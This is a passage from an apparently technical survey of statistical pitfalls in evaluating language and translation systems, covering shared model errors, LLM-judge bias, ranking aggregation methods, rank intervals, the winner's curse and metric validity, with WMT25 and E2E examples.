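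Extreme cases are also ambiguous. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Across the questions, the actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. Either shared misconceptions or mistakes in the answer key would produce this pattern.

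### Open-ended answers

Multiple-choice questions leave little room for variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests with many good answers, such as writing a motto or a product description. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 real user queries, with fairly random sampling. They used another model to convert each response into a vector and measured the similarity of two responses by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical texts.

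When a single model answered the same query several times, the average similarity of its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models gave the identical motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI shared phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" in descriptions of an iPhone case.

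Jiang and colleagues called this effect an artificial hivemind. For comparison, they reported that random pairs of responses have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. However, those responses mostly answer different queries, which lowers their similarity no matter who writes them. Two descriptions of an iPhone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a metaphor about time. In the current version of the paper, they describe the figure as only an illustration of the scale, not a matched baseline.

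*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline of response pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, so part of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. But the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, which the shared prompt alone does not explain.

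They also checked the best-known example, in which 25 models wrote a metaphor about time and the responses seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Of 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% used the river, 13.6% used the weaver, and the rest used many rarer images. Of the responses they obtained from Jiang and colleagues, 90.2% used the river. This contradicts the description of two groups, but the responses were still hardly varied. "Time" was also one of the least diverse of the 12 topics tested, and asking for variety in the prompt reliably made the responses more diverse.

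Neither study has a human baseline, so they cannot show that models' outputs are more alike than people's would be. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who compared the two on creative tasks and found that language models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did.

### Identical outputs

If two systems write the same text for an input, any metric that always gives the same text the same score rates them equally on that input. Whether the text is excellent or wrong, it provides no evidence about which system is better. Like the tied segment in the eight-segment example, such an input does not affect the result of a sign, Wilcoxon or randomization test.

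Suppose that two systems wrote identical texts for 200 of 400 inputs. On the other 200, system A leads by 3 points on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 20:

| Items scored | Number | Gap | Standard deviation | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 1.5 | 14.2 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Only those with different outputs | 200 | 3.0 | 20.0 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| A typical random half | 200 | 1.5 | 14.2 | 1.01 | 1.49 |

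Adding the 200 identical outputs halves the gap but leaves t almost unchanged. The strength of the evidence depends on how many inputs the systems differ on. The 630 E2E inputs therefore provide less evidence for comparing TGen with TNT1 than with TUDA, although the lower variance of similar systems' scores makes small gaps easier to detect.

Human ratings are different because one person may give the same text 70 points today and 80 tomorrow, and two people may disagree. If raters score identical outputs from two systems separately, any difference between the scores is noise. Evaluators can avoid this by collecting one rating and using it for both systems. The same applies to an LLM judge whose answers vary from run to run.

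### Judges that resemble the systems

Evaluators who use one language model to judge others usually leave the judge out of the ranking, because models tend to favour their own texts. Leaving it out does not help if the ranked systems make the same mistakes as the judge.

Suppose a judge has no answer key and marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. On 100 questions with four options each, the judge is right on 80, and models A and B are right on 60 each. Each model is right together with the judge on 55 questions and wrong together with it on 15. When both are wrong, A chooses the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of the 15 questions, while B does so on 5, the number expected by chance. The judge therefore gives A a score of 55 + 12 = 67 and B a score of 55 + 5 = 60, although the two are equally accurate. Testing on more questions would make this false gap more statistically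 significant.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards when they used the best model from a company or architecture as the judge. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company or architecture, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers as right or wrong, using 8,707 difficult questions that can be answered without seeing any options. They used CAPA to calculate the similarity between each judge and model from the multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct. It marked only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B as correct, although that model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

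Across all models, the average correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the model it scored was 0.84. Much of this comes from accuracy, because better models deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges more. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and all were significant. But they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which only approximates the quality of free-text answers, so some of the remaining correlation may be due to real quality. They also note that they did not establish causation.

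The evidence for translations and summaries is more indirect. Such texts usually have no single right answer, so a judge that favours similar systems would have to do so because they share its style or its misreadings of the source. Goel and colleagues suggest that similar stylistic preferences may influence a judge's scores, but they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. A human-written reference would give the judge something to check against, although one made by editing a competing system's output would favour related systems.

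Using several judges helps less if they resemble each other. With n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study titled "Nine judges, two effective votes". By this formula, a correlation of 0.44 is enough to reduce nine judges to two. In the earlier example, where changing the judge typically moved the gap by 1.5 points, averaging three judges with this correlation would lower the combined standard error only to about 1.55 points, not to 1.3.

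The latest translation contest with published results shows some of this resemblance. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) ranked systems automatically with three learned metrics and two LLM judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. For translations on which the five disagreed strongly, they counted how often each pair gave the lowest and highest relative scores. The two judges did so in about 9,600 cases, the fewest of any pair, compared with about 22,100 for Command A and the learned metric XCOMET-XL. Some of the judges' agreement must come from both being right, and the count cannot separate that from shared bias.

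Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known correct answers. For generated text, people would have to rate a sample of every system's outputs, because a sample from one system will not show whether the judge is biased towards another.

### Choosing the inputs on which outputs differ

Human ratings are expensive, so contest organisers often rate only part of the test set, usually chosen at random. The WMT25 organisers instead compared all the systems' translations of each source text using the character-based metric chrF, and chose the half of the data with the lowest average similarity. They reasoned that rating nearly identical translations uses up the budget and contributes little to the ranking.

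The method comes from Zouhar, Cui and Sachan's *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025). They took human ratings of nine language pairs from WMT's 2023 contest, selected between 5% and 50% of the items by different methods, and compared the resulting rankings with the one from all the items. Choosing the items with the most diverse outputs needed 77% as many items as random selection to do equally well. By that figure, WMT25's half would match a random sample of about 65% of the data. On a set of 17 summarisation systems, the method needed 89% as many items.

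In translation, it was even more efficient, at 71%, to choose items on which a good metric ranks the systems as it does over the whole test set. But if the metric overlooks some kind of error, this method may steer human raters away from the items that contain it. Choosing items by the diversity of their outputs requires no quality scores. Zouhar and colleagues advise against a third method, choosing the items with the lowest average scores, partly because hard items take longer to rate. If the scores come from a few of the competing models, this method also puts those models at a disadvantage.

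Choosing such items makes the gaps between systems look larger than they are. In the table above, A's lead is 1.5 points over all 400 inputs and 3 points over the 200 on which the outputs differ. If the systems are equally good on the unrated half, the gap on the rated half is exactly twice the true gap. If A also leads on the unrated half, but by less, the exaggeration is smaller. If B leads there, the exaggeration is more than twofold, and the order of the systems can even be wrong. Zouhar and colleagues tested whether the selection preserves the ranking, but their results do not show how much the gaps grow.

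The selection does not make false positives more likely, however. A randomization test swaps the two systems' outputs for an input, which leaves the same set of texts with the same average similarity (if the average covers both directions of chrF). The same inputs would therefore be chosen after any swap, so the p-value remains correct for the chosen half. In the table, t is 2.12 on the chosen half, compared with 2.11 on the whole set and typically 1.49 on a random half. It is no higher than on the whole set, to one decimal place, because the larger gap comes with a larger standard error. Choosing the inputs on which a metric favours A would make the p-value incorrect, because a swap would then change which inputs are chosen.

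Choosing the texts with the least similar outputs can overrepresent a system's occasional failures. If one of 18 systems copies the source text instead of translating it, its chrF with the others might fall from 60 to 10. That system is in 17 of the 153 pairs, so the average similarity for the text would drop by 5.6 points, which could be enough to move it into the chosen half. If a system fails on 5% of the test set and all of those texts are chosen, 10% of its human ratings will be for failed outputs. Several WMT25 systems did copy source text or write in the wrong language.

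But if every system makes the same mistake, the translations will be similar and the text will probably not be chosen. This does not affect the ranking, though the human raters will see few of the errors that the systems share. Scores on the chosen half are therefore a poor guide to the systems' absolute quality. In three of its six domains, WMT25 had also already kept only the source texts that a model predicted would be hardest to translate.

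Evaluators who also need the size of the gap can rate a small random sample from the other half. If A leads by 3 points on the chosen half and by about 0.4 on the sample, the estimated gap for the whole test set is the average of the two, 1.7 points.

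## How is a ranking built, and how certain is each place in it?

An evaluator who uses a single metric can sort the systems by score. Contests usually use several metrics, which the organisers have to combine before ranking the systems. In WMT25's results for English to Egyptian Arabic, the systems' average scores from the judge GPT-4.1 ranged from 23.2 to 84.5, while scores from the learned metric XCOMET-XL ranged from 0.15 to 0.39. A plain average of the two would depend almost entirely on GPT-4.1's scores.

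### Combining several metrics

The E2E organisers used fixed scales, dividing NIST and CIDEr by ten whichever systems took part. For WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues took the scale from the systems' own scores. Their formula, AutoRank, has four steps:

1. For each metric, subtract the median of the systems' scores.
2. Divide by the distance between the 25th percentile and the highest score.
3. Average the results over the metrics, with equal weights.
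4. Rescale the averages so that the best of N systems gets 1 and the worst gets N.

Starting the scale at the 25th percentile keeps very weak systems from stretching it. In the Egyptian Arabic results, scores from CometKiwi-XL, a learned metric that needs no reference, ranged from 0.262 to 0.658, but 28 of the 37 systems scored at least 0.526. If the organisers had divided by the full range, those 28 systems would all have been in the top third of the scale, and the differences between them would have had little effect.

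An AutoRank value looks like a place in the ranking, but it measures distance. For English to Bhojpuri, the organisers used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also matches words. The best of the 35 systems scored 40.6 and the worst 2.3. Wenyiil came second with 38.9, and its AutoRank is

1 + 34 × (40.6 − 38.9) / (40.6 − 2.3) = 2.5

The second step can change the order of the systems, but the last step never does. When two systems are compared on a metric, the median cancels out, leaving their score difference divided by the metric's divisor. Suppose A leads B by 2 points on a metric with a divisor of 10 and trails by 3 points on a metric with a divisor of 20. Since 2/10 − 3/20 = +0.05, A ranks higher. Then a new system enters with an outstanding score on the first metric, which widens that divisor to 16. Now 2/16 − 3/20 = −0.025, so B ranks higher, although the scores of A and B have not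 changed.

This seems to have happened in the Egyptian Arabic ranking, where Qwen3-235B finished just ahead of Gemma-3-27B, though both have an AutoRank of 10.7. Gemma scored higher on XCOMET-XL, while Qwen scored higher on CometKiwi-XL and with both LLM judges. The winner, Shy-hunyuan-MT, scored 0.388 on XCOMET-XL, far above the next best score of 0.345. Without Shy-hunyuan-MT, the divisor for XCOMET-XL falls from 0.168 to 0.130, which gives that metric more weight. Recalculating AutoRank from the published, rounded scores then puts Gemma ahead of Qwen. Such a reversal can matter because WMT25 also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate.

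With fixed scales, adding a new system cannot reverse the order of two others. But the evaluator has to choose the scales, and in the E2E Challenge a different divisor for CIDEr would have put Slug ahead of TGen.

### Means, medians and wins

Evaluators face a similar choice when they combine a system's scores over inputs or tasks. The mean is the usual method, but there are others. The median takes the middle score. A *paired* method counts on how many inputs one system beats another. The *Borda count* gives a system one point for every rival that it beats on an input. Here three systems answer seven inputs:

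| System | Inputs 1–4 | Inputs 5–6 | Input 7 | Mean | Median | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 64 | 100 | 64.0 | 55 | 4 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 60 | 61.4 | 60 | 9 |
| C | 61 | 50 | 50 | 56.3 | 61 | 8 |

A has the highest mean because of one exceptional output. C has the highest median and beats each of the others on four of the seven inputs. B wins the Borda count because it never comes last.

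The median and the paired method ignore how badly C does on the last three inputs. With the Borda count, as with AutoRank, removing one system can reorder the others. Without A, C gets four points and B gets three, so C overtakes B. The paired method avoids this, but it can produce a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) argued for paired methods after finding that the choice of method changed which system came first in about 30% of 296 evaluations. *What Are the Best Systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) proposed the Borda count for benchmarks that combine several tasks.

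The *Bradley-Terry model* turns wins and losses into scores. It assumes that system i beats system j with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in their scores. If d is 0.5, the better system wins 62% of the time. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies d by a number for each LLM judge, which the model estimates from the comparisons. With d still at 0.5, a discerning judge with the number 2 prefers the better system 73% of the time, and a poor judge with the number 0.2 only 52% of the time. In the paper's simulations, the ordinary model, which treats all judges alike, gave confidence intervals that missed the true scores more often as comparisons accumulated. The estimated number measures how well a judge agrees with the ranking the model has learned, so a group of judges with the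 same bias could still receive high numbers.

### Testing many pairs at once

Sorting the combined scores ranks the systems, but some neighbouring systems may differ only by chance. The 21 systems in the E2E Challenge make 210 pairs. If none of the systems really differed, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about ten false positives on average (210 × 0.05).

A correction for multiple comparisons limits the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so for 210 pairs the threshold is 0.05/210, or 0.00024. To be significant, a gap must then be about 3.7 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and detecting a true gap of a given size with 80% power takes about 2.6 times as many test items. With default settings, the p-values from sacreBLEU's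 bootstrap go no lower than about 0.001, so none of the 210 pairs could be significant at this threshold.

*Holm's correction* gives the same protection and detects more. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that is too large. With five tests:

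| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant after Holm's correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.05/5 = 0.01 | yes |
| 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | yes |
| 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | yes |
| 0.040 | 0.01 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | no |
| 0.300 | 0.01 | not reached | no |

Four of these p-values are below 0.05. Bonferroni's correction keeps one of them and Holm's keeps three.

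The looser thresholds still keep the probability of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose the null hypothesis is true for m of the pairs. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least m tests remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the m p-values to be 0.05/m or less, and the probability of that is at most m × 0.05/m, or 5%. The argument holds even if the tests are not independent, which matters here because each system takes part in 20 of the 210 comparisons.

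The number of tests to correct for depends on the question. If a team only wants to know which of the 20 other systems its own system beats, it has to correct for 20 comparisons.

### Rank ranges and clusters

Pairwise tests alone do not give a ranking, because system A may not differ significantly from B, or B from C, even though A is significantly better than C. Contest organisers therefore give each system a range of places.

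Kocmi and colleagues did this with the human scores for WMT25. They sorted the systems by average score and compared them with the Wilcoxon test, using a threshold of 0.05 and describing no correction for the number of tests. A system's range starts at its own place and expands in both directions until it meets a system that differs significantly. These are the first eight of the 19 entries for English to Ukrainian, where the organisers also had people rate a human translation:

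| Place | Entry | Average human score | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 90.3 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Algharb | 90.0 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Wenyiil | 89.5 | 1–3 |
| 4 | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 88.4 | 4–5 |
| 5 | GemTrans | 88.2 | 4–5 |
| 6 | GPT-4.1 | 87.9 | 6–7 |
| 7 | Human translation | 87.3 | 5–8 |
| 8 | UvA-MT | 86.4 | 7–9 |

GPT-4.1 scored significantly lower than GemTrans with a gap of only 0.3 points, but the human translation's gap of 0.9 points below GemTrans is not significant. This can happen because the organisers sorted the systems by average score, and the Wilcoxon test does not compare averages.

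The ranges can also be too narrow. GemTrans's range ends at place 5 because GPT-4.1, at place 6, is significantly worse. But the tests found no significant difference between GemTrans and the human translation at place 7. If the human translation is actually better, GemTrans could belong in place 6, outside its range.

The organisers then divided the ranking into *significance clusters*, so that no range in one cluster overlaps with a range in another. The first three systems form one cluster. The second runs from place 4 to place 16, because each range in it overlaps with another. Sharing a cluster is therefore poor evidence that two systems are equally good. For example, the second cluster includes both Shy-hunyuan-MT, with a range of 4–5, and CommandA, with a range of 14–16, although their scores are 4.4 points apart.

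### Ranking with TrueSkill

In the E2E Challenge, Dušek and colleagues built the human ranking from pairwise comparisons. Crowd workers ranked five systems' descriptions of the same restaurant. Each of these rankings contains ten pairwise comparisons, so the 2,979 rankings for quality gave 29,790. On average, the workers compared 9.5 of the 21 systems on each input.

The organisers turned these results into a ranking with *TrueSkill*, an algorithm that estimates each system's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after every comparison. The estimates hardly change if the system with the higher estimate wins, but they change a lot if it loses. The final estimates depend on which comparisons the algorithm receives, so the organisers ran it 200 times on random samples of comparisons. A system's rank range covers the places it held in at least 95% of the runs.

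For quality, Slug had a skill estimate of 0.300 and a range of 1–1, so it was the only system in the first cluster. The second cluster contained 13 systems, from TUDA, with an estimate of 0.228 and a range of 2–4, to Harv, with an estimate of −0.012 and a range of 11–14. TUDA was clearly ahead of Harv, but as in the WMT25 table, a chain of overlapping ranges put them in the same cluster.

### Intervals from counting tests

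Neuhof and Benjamini construct a *rank interval*, a range of places with a stated probability of containing a system's true place, by counting significant differences. Each pair of systems gets two one-sided tests, one in each direction. With place 1 as the best of M systems,

- best possible place = 1 + the number of systems that are significantly better
- worst possible place = M − the number of systems that are significantly worse

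If 3 of the other 20 systems are significantly better than a system and 12 are significantly worse, its interval runs from 4 to 9, because the tests cannot separate it from the remaining five, and each of those may be above or below it. The interval does not depend on the order of the systems in the table, so the problem with GemTrans's range would not arise.

The interval is valid only if the evaluator corrects for multiple comparisons, and the correction depends on how readers will use the ranking. For a 95% interval for one system chosen in advance, Neuhof and Benjamini apply Holm's correction separately to the 20 tests in each direction, with a threshold of 0.025 for each group. Readers who look at the table first and then ask about the top system need *simultaneous* intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing every system's true place at once. For these, the evaluator has to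 treat all 420 one-sided tests as a single group, which makes the intervals wider.

Resampling the test set and recording each system's place, known as bootstrapping, is less reliable than counting tests. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) simulated benchmarks with known true scores. When no systems were tied, 95% bootstrap intervals and intervals from counting tests both contained the true place at least 98% of the time. With ties, coverage was still 98% for the counting method but fell to 66% for the bootstrap.

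The bootstrap handles ties poorly because the interval for a tied system should, by definition, contain every place that the tied systems share. If ten systems are exactly equal, each interval should run from 1 to 10. But a system that scored in the middle of the group on the observed test set will rarely come first or last in a resample, so its interval is too narrow. The same concern applies to ranges from repeated TrueSkill runs. Exact ties are unlikely in practice, but a contest may well include several systems whose true scores are too close to separate.

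The correction often has only a modest effect. Neuhof and Benjamini used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate scores for 45 language models from human votes in Chatbot Arena, then applied the counting method. Their 95% intervals were the same as the site's published ranges for 23 models and wider for 21. Both methods placed Gemini-2.5-Pro clearly first. The intervals for the next seven models started at place 2 or 4 and ended at place 7 or 8. Claude-sonnet-4, at place 32, had a published range of 27–32 and a corrected interval of 25–35.

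### A place on one task and a place on the next

A leaderboard often combines many tasks, and an overall place can hide large differences between them. In MMLU data covering 15 models and 57 subjects, Neuhof and Benjamini found clear groups of models in clinical knowledge but hardly any significant differences in virology. They counted 27 of the 57 subjects as uninformative because at least 14 of the 15 models could have been among the top three.

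Someone choosing a system for a new task needs a different interval, which Neuhof and Benjamini call a *prediction interval*. They first calculate a rank interval for each system on every task. For each system, they then sort its best possible places over the N tasks in one list and its worst possible places in another. The prediction interval runs from the value at position (N + 1) × a/2, rounded down, in the list of best places to the value at position (N + 1) × (1 − a/2), rounded up, in the list of worst places. Here a is the share of new tasks on which the evaluator accepts that the interval may be wrong, in addition to the errors in the task-level intervals.

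If the new task comes from the same source as the old ones, its best possible place is equally likely to fall at any position in the sorted list. The MMLU example uses 47 subjects and sets a to 0.5, so the interval runs from the 12th entry in the sorted list of best places to the 36th entry in the sorted list of worst places. The task-level intervals may be wrong 5% of the time, so the guaranteed coverage is only 1 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 45%.

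A stronger guarantee needs many tasks. The value of a must be at least 2/(N + 1), because below that the formula refers to positions that do not exist. For a translation contest with 16 language pairs, the method could guarantee at most 83%, and the interval would then run from the system's best place on any language pair to its worst. The method also assumes that the language pairs are a random sample, but organisers choose them by hand. Adding tasks does not necessarily narrow a prediction interval, because the rank of a system that is first in Czech and tenth in Japanese will still vary across 50 languages.

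### Why the top score is too high

Uncertainty about places also distorts the scores themselves. Suppose that two systems are equally good and their scores have the same standard error, σ. Each score is right on average, but the higher of the two is too high on average, because the system that was luckier on this test set comes first. If the scores are roughly normal and have a correlation of r, the winner's score exceeds its true value by an average of

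σ × √((1 − r)/π)

With 500 questions, 50% accuracy and unrelated scores, σ is 2.24 points, and the winner of two equally good systems scores 1.26 points too high on average. With ten equally good systems, the excess is about 3.4 points. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. It shrinks when the systems tend to succeed on the same inputs, and nearly disappears when the best system is far ahead, because luck then hardly affects who wins.

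Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on 14 benchmarks for language models. ("SOTA" stands for state of the art, the best result so far.) Their method is a bootstrap with smaller samples:

1. From N test items, draw about N^0.9 at random with replacement (268 when N is 500), and rank all the models on them.
2. Take the model that comes first, and subtract its score on the whole test set from its score on the drawn items.
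3. Average this difference over 5,000 draws, and multiply it by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a larger test set has less noise.

This calculation gives the amount to subtract from the top score. Repeating it for second or third place gives the correction for that place. The calculation uses smaller samples because an ordinary bootstrap treats small gaps in the observed scores as real. Smaller samples are noisier, so nearly tied models swap places more often.

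The researchers also recorded how often each model held each place in the resamples. They define a model's 80% rank interval as the places left after removing the 10% of resamples where it ranked highest and the 10% where it ranked lowest. A *tier* is a group of neighbouring models whose intervals all share at least one place. This rule is stricter than the one for the E2E and WMT25 clusters, which requires only a chain of overlaps.

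| Benchmark | Test items | Models | Top score | Corrected top score | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, two entries shared first place in February 2026. They ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place entry ranked first in 26.4%. The rank intervals ran from 1 to 6 for both leaders and from 5 to 21 for both entries tied for places 9 and 10. In the airline domain of Tau2, a test of customer-service agents, five of the seven models shared the top tier.

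The correction of 0.9 points for the leaders of SWE-bench Verified is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025. The median increase was 0.8 points. The correction for third place was 0.6 points, so the leaders' advantage over that entry shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1.

AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench are closest to the evaluations in translation and summarisation, because in both, LLM judges score open-ended answers to users' requests. Their corrections were among the smallest, at 0.54 and 0.09 points, and they have the most test items. These figures don't include the variation that new answers or repeated judging would add.

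To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and scored the selected models on the other. Without the correction, the winner's scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.38 points. The correction reduced this to 0.73. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, it reduced the average excess over the true score from 1.41 to 0.21 points. But the typical error of a single score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, so the method removes most of the bias but leaves much of the random error.

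The correction can also go too far. In a simulation of two models with true accuracies of 50% and 60% on 500 items, the excess was almost zero, but the method still subtracted 0.18 points. The rank intervals can also overstate uncertainty, because the resamples contain fewer items than the test set. The better model would come first on about 99.9% of new 500-item test sets, but it came first in only 96.9% of the resamples.

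The size of the leading tier also depends on the level the evaluator chooses for the intervals. On SWE-bench Verified, the tier contains 13 models with 80% intervals, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%.

The winner's curse shrinks at the same rate as a standard error, so halving it takes four times as many test items. An evaluator who needs only an unbiased score for the winner can choose the winner on one set of items and report its score on another.

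## Does a better metric score mean better text?

Error bars, rank intervals and the correction for the winner's curse all concern a system's metric score. That score is useful only if it rises and falls with human judgments of quality. A metric's *validity* is how closely its scores follow those judgments.

A significance test estimates the gap between two systems' average metric scores. If the metric favours one system for a reason unrelated to quality, more test items give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap. Suppose that people would rate system B's outputs one point higher than system A's on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The metric agrees with people, except that it adds two points to every output in a formal style, and all of A's outputs are formal. A therefore leads by one point on the metric. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 20, a two-sided test at the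 5% level has these chances of finding a significant lead:

| Test items | Standard error | Significant lead for A | Significant lead for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 400 | 1.0 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 52% | below 0.01% |
| 6,400 | 0.25 | 98% | practically 0% |

With 100 items the test usually finds no significant difference, and with 6,400 it almost always gives a significant result in favour of the worse system. Pairing does not help, because the worse system gets its metric bonus on easy and hard inputs alike. Graham and colleagues' comparison with human judgements showed that a different significance test would not help either. A system can get this bonus by accident, or because its developers optimised it for the metric.

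### Measuring validity

Researchers measure a metric's validity by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same outputs. *Pearson's correlation* shows how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of system pairs that the metric and the human ratings put in the same order, so guessing at random would average 50%. *Kendall's tau* expresses the same information on a scale from −1 to 1 and, when there are no ties, equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1.

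One very weak system can make a useless metric look excellent:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 61 |
| B | 82 | 63 |
| C | 81 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 62 |
| E | 40 | 30 |

Among the first four systems, Pearson's correlation is exactly 0 and the metric orders three of the six pairs correctly. Adding E raises the correlation to 0.995, because the line now runs from E to the group at the top. Pairwise accuracy rises only to 70%, since E adds four easy pairs, and the metric still cannot distinguish A from D. Mathur and colleagues drew attention to the effect of outliers in 2020. The organisers of WMT's metrics task, who compare automatic metrics with human ratings every year, now rely on measures based on the order of the systems.

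*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) evaluated metrics by pairwise accuracy, using 2.3 million human judgements of sentences from 4,380 translation systems. A pooled correlation would have been misleading because some metrics have different scales in different languages. Paid bilingual annotators rated each translation from 0 to 100 against the source text, without seeing a reference. The systems in a pair always translated the same sentences, usually about 500.

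The next table gives the accuracy of four metrics in per cent. The first column covers all pairs of systems, the second covers pairs whose human ratings differed significantly, and the third covers the closer of these pairs, with p between 0.001 and 0.05. The last column covers pairs without a significant difference and is calculated from the first two.

| Metric | All pairs (3,344) | Significant (1,717) | Narrowly significant (541) | Not significant (1,627) |
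|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4 | 96.5 | 90.6 | 70 |
| COMET without a reference | 83.2 | 95.3 | 89.1 | 70 |
| chrF | 75.6 | 89.5 | 75.0 | 61 |
| BLEU | 74.6 | 88.2 | 74.3 | 60 |

BLEU's accuracy of 88.2% on the significant pairs depends heavily on the easy ones. Where people saw a real but modest difference, BLEU ranked about a quarter of the pairs wrongly. In the last column, the human ranking is itself partly due to chance, so no metric could come close to 100%. Accuracy also varied with the kind of text. On 78 pairs of systems that translated parliamentary discussions, COMET ranked 93.6% correctly and BLEU 61.5%. Kocmi and colleagues recommended using a learned metric such as COMET as the main metric and advised researchers to stop using BLEU.

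### The metrics tasks of 2025 and 2026

The ranking of metrics looked quite different four years later. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 metrics with human ratings in 16 language pairs. For whole systems they used *soft pairwise accuracy*. For each pair of systems, it takes one p-value from the human ratings and one from the metric scores, both one-sided, and gives the metric a credit of

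1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|

If the human ratings favour system A with p = 0.01 and the metric does so with p = 0.03, the credit is 0.98. If the metric favours B, its p-value for A's advantage might be 0.97, and the credit is 0.04. If the human ratings leave the matter open with p = 0.40 and the metric gives p = 0.01, the credit is 0.61, so the measure also penalises unjustified confidence. For single segments, Lavie and colleagues compared only translations of the same source text and counted ties as a possible outcome. These are the averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

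| Metric | Type | Whole systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | word overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | learned | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | learned | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | learned, reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi-22 | learned, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
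| Sentinel-src | learned, reads only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM judges were best at ranking systems but poor at comparing single translations, and chrF and BLEU beat COMET at both tasks. The two Sentinel metrics are controls, deliberately designed without the information needed to evaluate a translation. CometKiwi-22 ranked systems less accurately than one of them, Sentinel-cand, which cannot measure whether a translation matches its source.

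To check whether the new measure had caused the surprising result, Lavie and colleagues switched to ordinary pairwise accuracy. The scores hardly changed, at 0.783 for chrF and 0.701 for COMET-22. They suspect the test data instead. The texts were longer than in earlier years and deliberately hard, the languages were more varied, and each language pair had fewer segments. COMET-22 was also trained mostly on ratings from 2017 to 2019, when translation systems were weaker and made different errors. A validity figure therefore applies to the kinds of text, language and system researchers measured it on.

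WMT (2026) changed both the references and the way people scored translations for its 2026 metrics task. According to the task description, people post-edited machine output to make the references, or a program selected them. Annotators saw three translations of the same text together, marked the errors, and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. In earlier years they had scored translations separately.

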